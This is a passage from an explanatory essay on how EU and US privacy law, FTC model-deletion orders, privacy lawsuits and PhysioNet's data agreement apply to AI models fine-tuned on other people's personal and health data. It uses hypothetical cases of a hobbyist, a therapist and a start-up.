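The proposed changes to the GDPR matter more. The Commission wanted the law to state that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest (Article 88c), and to add an exception to the ban on processing special categories of personal data. A Council of the EU paper asked national governments for their views on both. In May 2026 a compromise text dropped three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms, including the AI clause (Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026)), but the clause was back by October.

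On 21 October the national governments agreed on their position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, allow some use of sensitive data for training AI models with new safeguards, and clarify the legal basis for AI training (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Negotiations on a final text can start only after the European Parliament settles its own position, which it had not done when White wrote.

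The campaign group noyb, which strongly opposes the change, believes the AI clause would make almost any use of personal data lawful if it happens "in the context of AI" (noyb's *AI* (2026)). It thinks this would cover people who were never a company's customers and chats from decades ago. noyb is mainly worried about large technology companies, but if the clause is as broad as it fears, Tom could rely on it too, since he also trains a model. His friends would then have to object afterwards instead of being asked first. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026) describes the right to object as largely theoretical once the data is in a trained model.

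The clause alone would not permit fine-tuning on Mira's diagnosis, because health data would still need an exception under Article 9. The Commission's proposed exception seems designed for sensitive data that ends up in a dataset by accident. Developers would have to try to avoid collecting it, remove what they find, and, if removal takes disproportionate effort, keep the model from revealing it. The exception might help someone who overlooked a few messages in a large archive, but it fits the therapist's case badly because the session notes are sensitive throughout and the therapist chose them for that content.

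The governments' refusal to change the definition of personal data also protects bystanders. Under the Commission's proposal, information that identifies someone would not necessarily count as personal data for a holder who can't identify them. A stranger who downloaded Tom's adapter and had never heard of Mira could have claimed that the GDPR didn't apply to the file, even though her colleagues could recognise her from it.

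None of the changes that White or noyb describes alters the household exemption, so Ana could keep her diary model under either version of the law.

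## United States law and its thresholds

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. Federal and state laws cover particular kinds of data or businesses, and several apply only above a certain size. If Tom, Mira and Jonas's therapist were Americans, the rules for a model trained on Mira's diagnosis would depend mostly on who trained it and how they got the information. The same would be true of a three-person start-up with $2 million in annual revenue that fine-tunes a companion app for cancer patients.

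### HIPAA and the record that leaves the hospital

The main federal law on medical privacy is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). It restricts how those it covers use and disclose patients' information and requires them to keep it secure. According to HHS's *Covered Entities and Business Associates*, HIPAA applies to covered entities and their business associates. Covered entities are health insurers, certain billing intermediaries and most health care providers. Business associates are companies that handle patients' data for them. Tom belongs to neither group, so HIPAA doesn't apply to him, even if his chat log contains diagnoses.

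HIPAA covers doctors and psychologists who submit transactions such as insurance claims electronically, according to *Are You a Covered Entity?*, a page from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. A therapist who takes only cash and never files a claim may fall outside HIPAA, though state confidentiality rules still apply. Therapists who are covered need a written contract with any company that handles their therapy notes, including a fine-tuning service.

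The record itself can also leave HIPAA's protection. Suppose Mira asks her hospital to send her file to the start-up's app.

| Who holds Mira's record | Does HIPAA protect it? |
|---|---|
| The hospital | Yes |
| An app that the hospital provides to patients | Yes, because the app's maker is a business associate |
| An app that Mira chose herself | No |
| Tom, after Mira forwards him a copy | No |

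The US health department, HHS, says HIPAA doesn't limit what the patient or an app the patient chose does with the data once the app receives it. The hospital isn't liable if the app later has a breach, and it generally can't refuse to send the data just because the app stores it unencrypted or will share it for research.

There is a good reason for this, since patients would have little control over their records if hospitals could veto their choice of where to send them. But Mira, who trusts the file because it came from a hospital, may not realise that it lost its main legal protection when it moved to her phone.

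### Thresholds in California and New York

California's Consumer Privacy Act gives residents rights to see and delete their data, but only against for-profit businesses that meet at least one of these tests:

- annual revenue above $26.625 million
- buying, selling or sharing the personal information of at least 100,000 residents or households a year
- earning at least half of annual revenue from selling or sharing personal information

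"Sharing" here means passing data on for targeted advertising. So the start-up could fine-tune on the conversations of 300,000 Californians without being covered by the law, as long as it didn't buy the data, sell it or pass it to advertisers. Its revenue would have to grow about thirteenfold to meet the first test. Tom isn't a business, and a therapist working alone is very unlikely to meet any of the tests.

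California's law is otherwise well suited to fine-tuned models. Since January 2025, it has specified that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. This is clearer than European law, but Californians can use it only against businesses large enough to be covered.

Two newer state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, cover the most capable AI models. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Their main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish safety frameworks and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

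SB 53 also has a computing threshold, which is even higher than the European one. It covers developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, about 400 million times as many as one pass over a million tokens takes with Inkling. In any case, the law addresses catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

### Health-data laws without a minimum size

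Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which came into force in 2024, covers organisations that do business in the state or aim their products at its residents, whatever their revenue. Small businesses got three extra months to comply, but no exemption. The start-up would need consent to collect health data for anything beyond the service a user asked for, and would have to delete the data on request.

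The Act leaves out data that HIPAA already protects, so it mostly applies once a record reaches an app that HIPAA doesn't cover. It can also protect people who aren't the company's customers. If Tom tells the companion about Mira's cancer, she may have rights over that information, and she can sue under the state's consumer protection law. A hobbyist with no business is probably outside the Act. Nevada has a similar law but doesn't let individuals sue under it.

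Federal policy has moved the other way. Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule* reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has rescinded a policy requiring health apps to warn users when their medical data is breached.

### When the FTC orders a company to delete a model

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices by companies of any size. Its strongest remedy in this area is an order to delete the model as well as the data. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces this remedy to the 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, which had to delete any algorithms built even partly from data illegally collected from Facebook users. The FTC used it again in 2021 against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, and in 2023 against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of facial recognition.

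The Everalbum order is the clearest parallel for fine-tuning. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* covers any model developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users. The company had 90 days to destroy such models and confirm the destruction in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It also had to get users' explicit consent before training face recognition on their pictures again.

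Under the same wording, the start-up would have to destroy its fine-tuned model's adapter even if only one training example in a thousand came from misused data. It could keep the base model, because the developer trained that model without the misused data. The order would bind the start-up and anyone who knew about the order and acted with the start-up, but not strangers who had already downloaded the adapter.

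The FTC's power to order deletion is fairly secure, though open to dispute. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that a section of the FTC Act did not let the agency make companies hand over past profits. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, Wilf-Townsend argues that the FTC can still order deletion after this ruling because deletion controls future behaviour and involves no money.

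The FTC may no longer want to use this power. In March 2026 it settled a case alleging that the dating service OkCupid had given an unrelated company nearly three million user photos, along with location data, without restricting their use. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars OkCupid and its affiliate from misrepresenting their privacy practices, but it includes no fine and doesn't require anyone to delete photos or models.

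Clarifai, the facial recognition company that received the photos, deleted them anyway, although the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that the company certified the deletion to the FTC in April 2026 and said it had also deleted the models trained on the photos. Clarifai had received the photos in 2014, about twelve years earlier.

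According to Law360, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said on the day of the settlement that people see deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", but that all options remained on the table. DiResta (2026) describes a wider shift in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government told the FTC to review past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake customer reviews, because the possibility of misuse did not make the tool itself illegal. The same reasoning would probably protect the developers of WeClone.

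The FTC still pursues false claims, including those made by small firms. DiResta mentions two companies that agreed to pay $25,000 each over false claims that an advertising service listened to people's conversations. The start-up would risk FTC action if it promised never to train on users' chats and then trained on them. The FTC's case would be much weaker if the start-up had promised nothing.

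This focus on deception leaves out bystanders, because nobody promised them anything. Mira never read a privacy policy before she told Tom about her cancer. The FTC could still argue that training on her secrets is unfair because it causes her harm she can't reasonably avoid, but the agency now seems reluctant to bring that more ambitious kind of case. The FTC also has little authority over Tom unless he turns his clone into a business.

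### Suing for invasion of privacy

Mira can't sue under HIPAA, which only the authorities can enforce. But most states let people sue for invasion of privacy, regardless of the defendant's size. If Tom publishes his adapter, her best claim is probably public disclosure of private facts. She would generally have to show that he widely publicized something private, that a reasonable person would find this highly offensive, and that the public had no legitimate interest in it.

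Her diagnosis easily meets most of these conditions, but publicity is harder to prove. Tom has published a file of numbers, and the diagnosis comes out only when somebody asks the model the right question. A court might treat publishing the file like posting the message itself, or it might require proof that the model had revealed the diagnosis to a wide audience. If Tom had kept the model at home, this claim would fail. A claim for intrusion would also be weak, because Mira sent him the messages herself.

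Cloning a person can give rise to a different claim, for unauthorised use of their name or likeness. A former partner who finds a public bot of herself might bring this claim, but many states are stricter about commercial uses than private ones. New York doesn't recognise the general privacy claims and mainly restricts the use of a person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade. Illinois protects biometric data more strongly than most states. Its law on face scans and voiceprints lets people sue individuals as well as companies, though it isn't clear whether training a voice clone creates a voiceprint.

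Even a lawsuit that Mira would win may not be worth bringing. Lawyers who work for a share of the damages have little reason to sue a hobbyist with no money, and the case could put her diagnosis in a public court file.

| | Tom | The therapist | The start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | No | If claims go out electronically | Only when it works for a covered entity |
| California's privacy law | No | Almost certainly not | Not at its current size |
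| Main duties of SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | No | No |
| Washington's health-data law | Probably not | Possibly, for data outside HIPAA | Yes, if it serves people there |
| FTC | Only for business activity | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy lawsuits | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### PhysioNet's contract

A contract can cover people and data that these laws leave out. PhysioNet is a website that distributes medical data for research, including MIMIC, a large collection of records from a Boston hospital. The hospital removed names and other identifiers to HIPAA's standard, so HIPAA no longer covers the records. Ethics boards also waived the requirement for patients' consent. The patients' main remaining protection is an agreement that each researcher has to sign.

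According to PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?*, applicants for data access must complete a course on research ethics, and staff check whether they have a legitimate interest in the data, which usually takes one to two weeks. Each person needs their own access, even within a team or a class.

PhysioNet's agreement allows only scientific research, so the start-up could not use MIMIC to train its commercial companion. Researchers also may not try to identify patients or share access with anyone else, and they must report anything that might reveal who a patient is. These duties continue after the agreement ends.

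The ban on sharing access extends to AI companies. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) gave sending the data to ChatGPT or through OpenAI's API as examples of forbidden uses, and suggested Microsoft's Azure service with human review switched off. Its *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) strongly recommends running models locally. Researchers who use a cloud service must make sure the provider doesn't keep the data, train its own models on it or let staff read it.

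A normal fine-tuning service would struggle to meet these conditions because it has to store the training file at least until training ends. For a small actor with legitimate access to MIMIC, training at home is therefore safer, both for complying with the contract and for protecting patients' privacy.

The restrictions also apply to models trained on the data. In *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), PhysioNet tells researchers to treat any model derived from MIMIC as sensitive and to share it only on PhysioNet, under the same agreement. *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025) describes a LoRA adapter released on these terms, with a ban on uploading it to public sites such as Hugging Face. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026), the researchers withheld their MIMIC models altogether because of the risk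 of memorisation.

Both teams followed the rules voluntarily, and it is hard to tell how many others do. PhysioNet concedes that it can't verify what outside services do with data, and there seems to be no public record of it catching or punishing a researcher who sent records to one. Researchers often judge for themselves what is safe. For *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients*, a team working with MIMIC used the AI company Cohere after deciding that its data handling was good enough. The team also occasionally used OpenAI's interface directly, after its own checks, although the 2023 guidance it cited listed that interface as an example of what the agreement prohibits.

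Readers often can't tell from a published paper whether a study followed privacy rules. *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics*, a review of studies on children's medical text from various sources, found that 34 of 40 did not indicate whether they had used HIPAA-compliant models. The omission doesn't mean that those studies broke any rules.

A researcher who posts a MIMIC adapter on Hugging Face breaks the contract, but it doesn't bind people who download the adapter and never signed the contract.

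### Should small actors be exempt?

The best argument for size thresholds is that many compliance costs are about the same for small and large firms. A 2019 economic assessment prepared for California's attorney general put the initial cost of complying with the state's privacy law at about $50,000 for a firm with fewer than 20 employees. That amount is negligible for Google but might be a month's payroll for a start-up. Strict rules can also benefit large companies by keeping out competitors.

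Research would suffer too. A student who wants to test whether small models memorise names may have no lawyer, budget or ethics board. Much of what the public knows about leakage comes from cheap experiments that almost anyone could repeat. DiResta recounts that when the FTC reconsidered the Rytr case, it relied on chair Andrew Ferguson's earlier warning about "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle".

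But if Mira's employer learns about her cancer from a chatbot, it makes no difference to her whether a company with $500 million in revenue or a man with a gaming computer trained it. Revenue roughly indicates how many people a developer could harm, but not how badly it could harm each of them. Small developers are also less likely to have someone who would notice a leak, or the money to pay for the damage.

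Each argument is right about a different set of duties. Audits, published frameworks and formal risk assessments are expensive, so it makes sense to require them only from organisations that affect many people. But keeping an adapter private, or deleting it when someone in the data objects, costs Tom a few dollars at most, so it is hard to see why being small should exempt him. US law already takes this approach in the Take It Down Act, whose ban on publishing intimate images applies to individuals as well as companies.

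A similar rule against publishing models trained on other people's secrets would have to be narrow, because courts might treat model weights as speech, which the US Constitution strongly protects. Like PhysioNet's agreement, the rule would also depend on somebody finding out what was in the training data.
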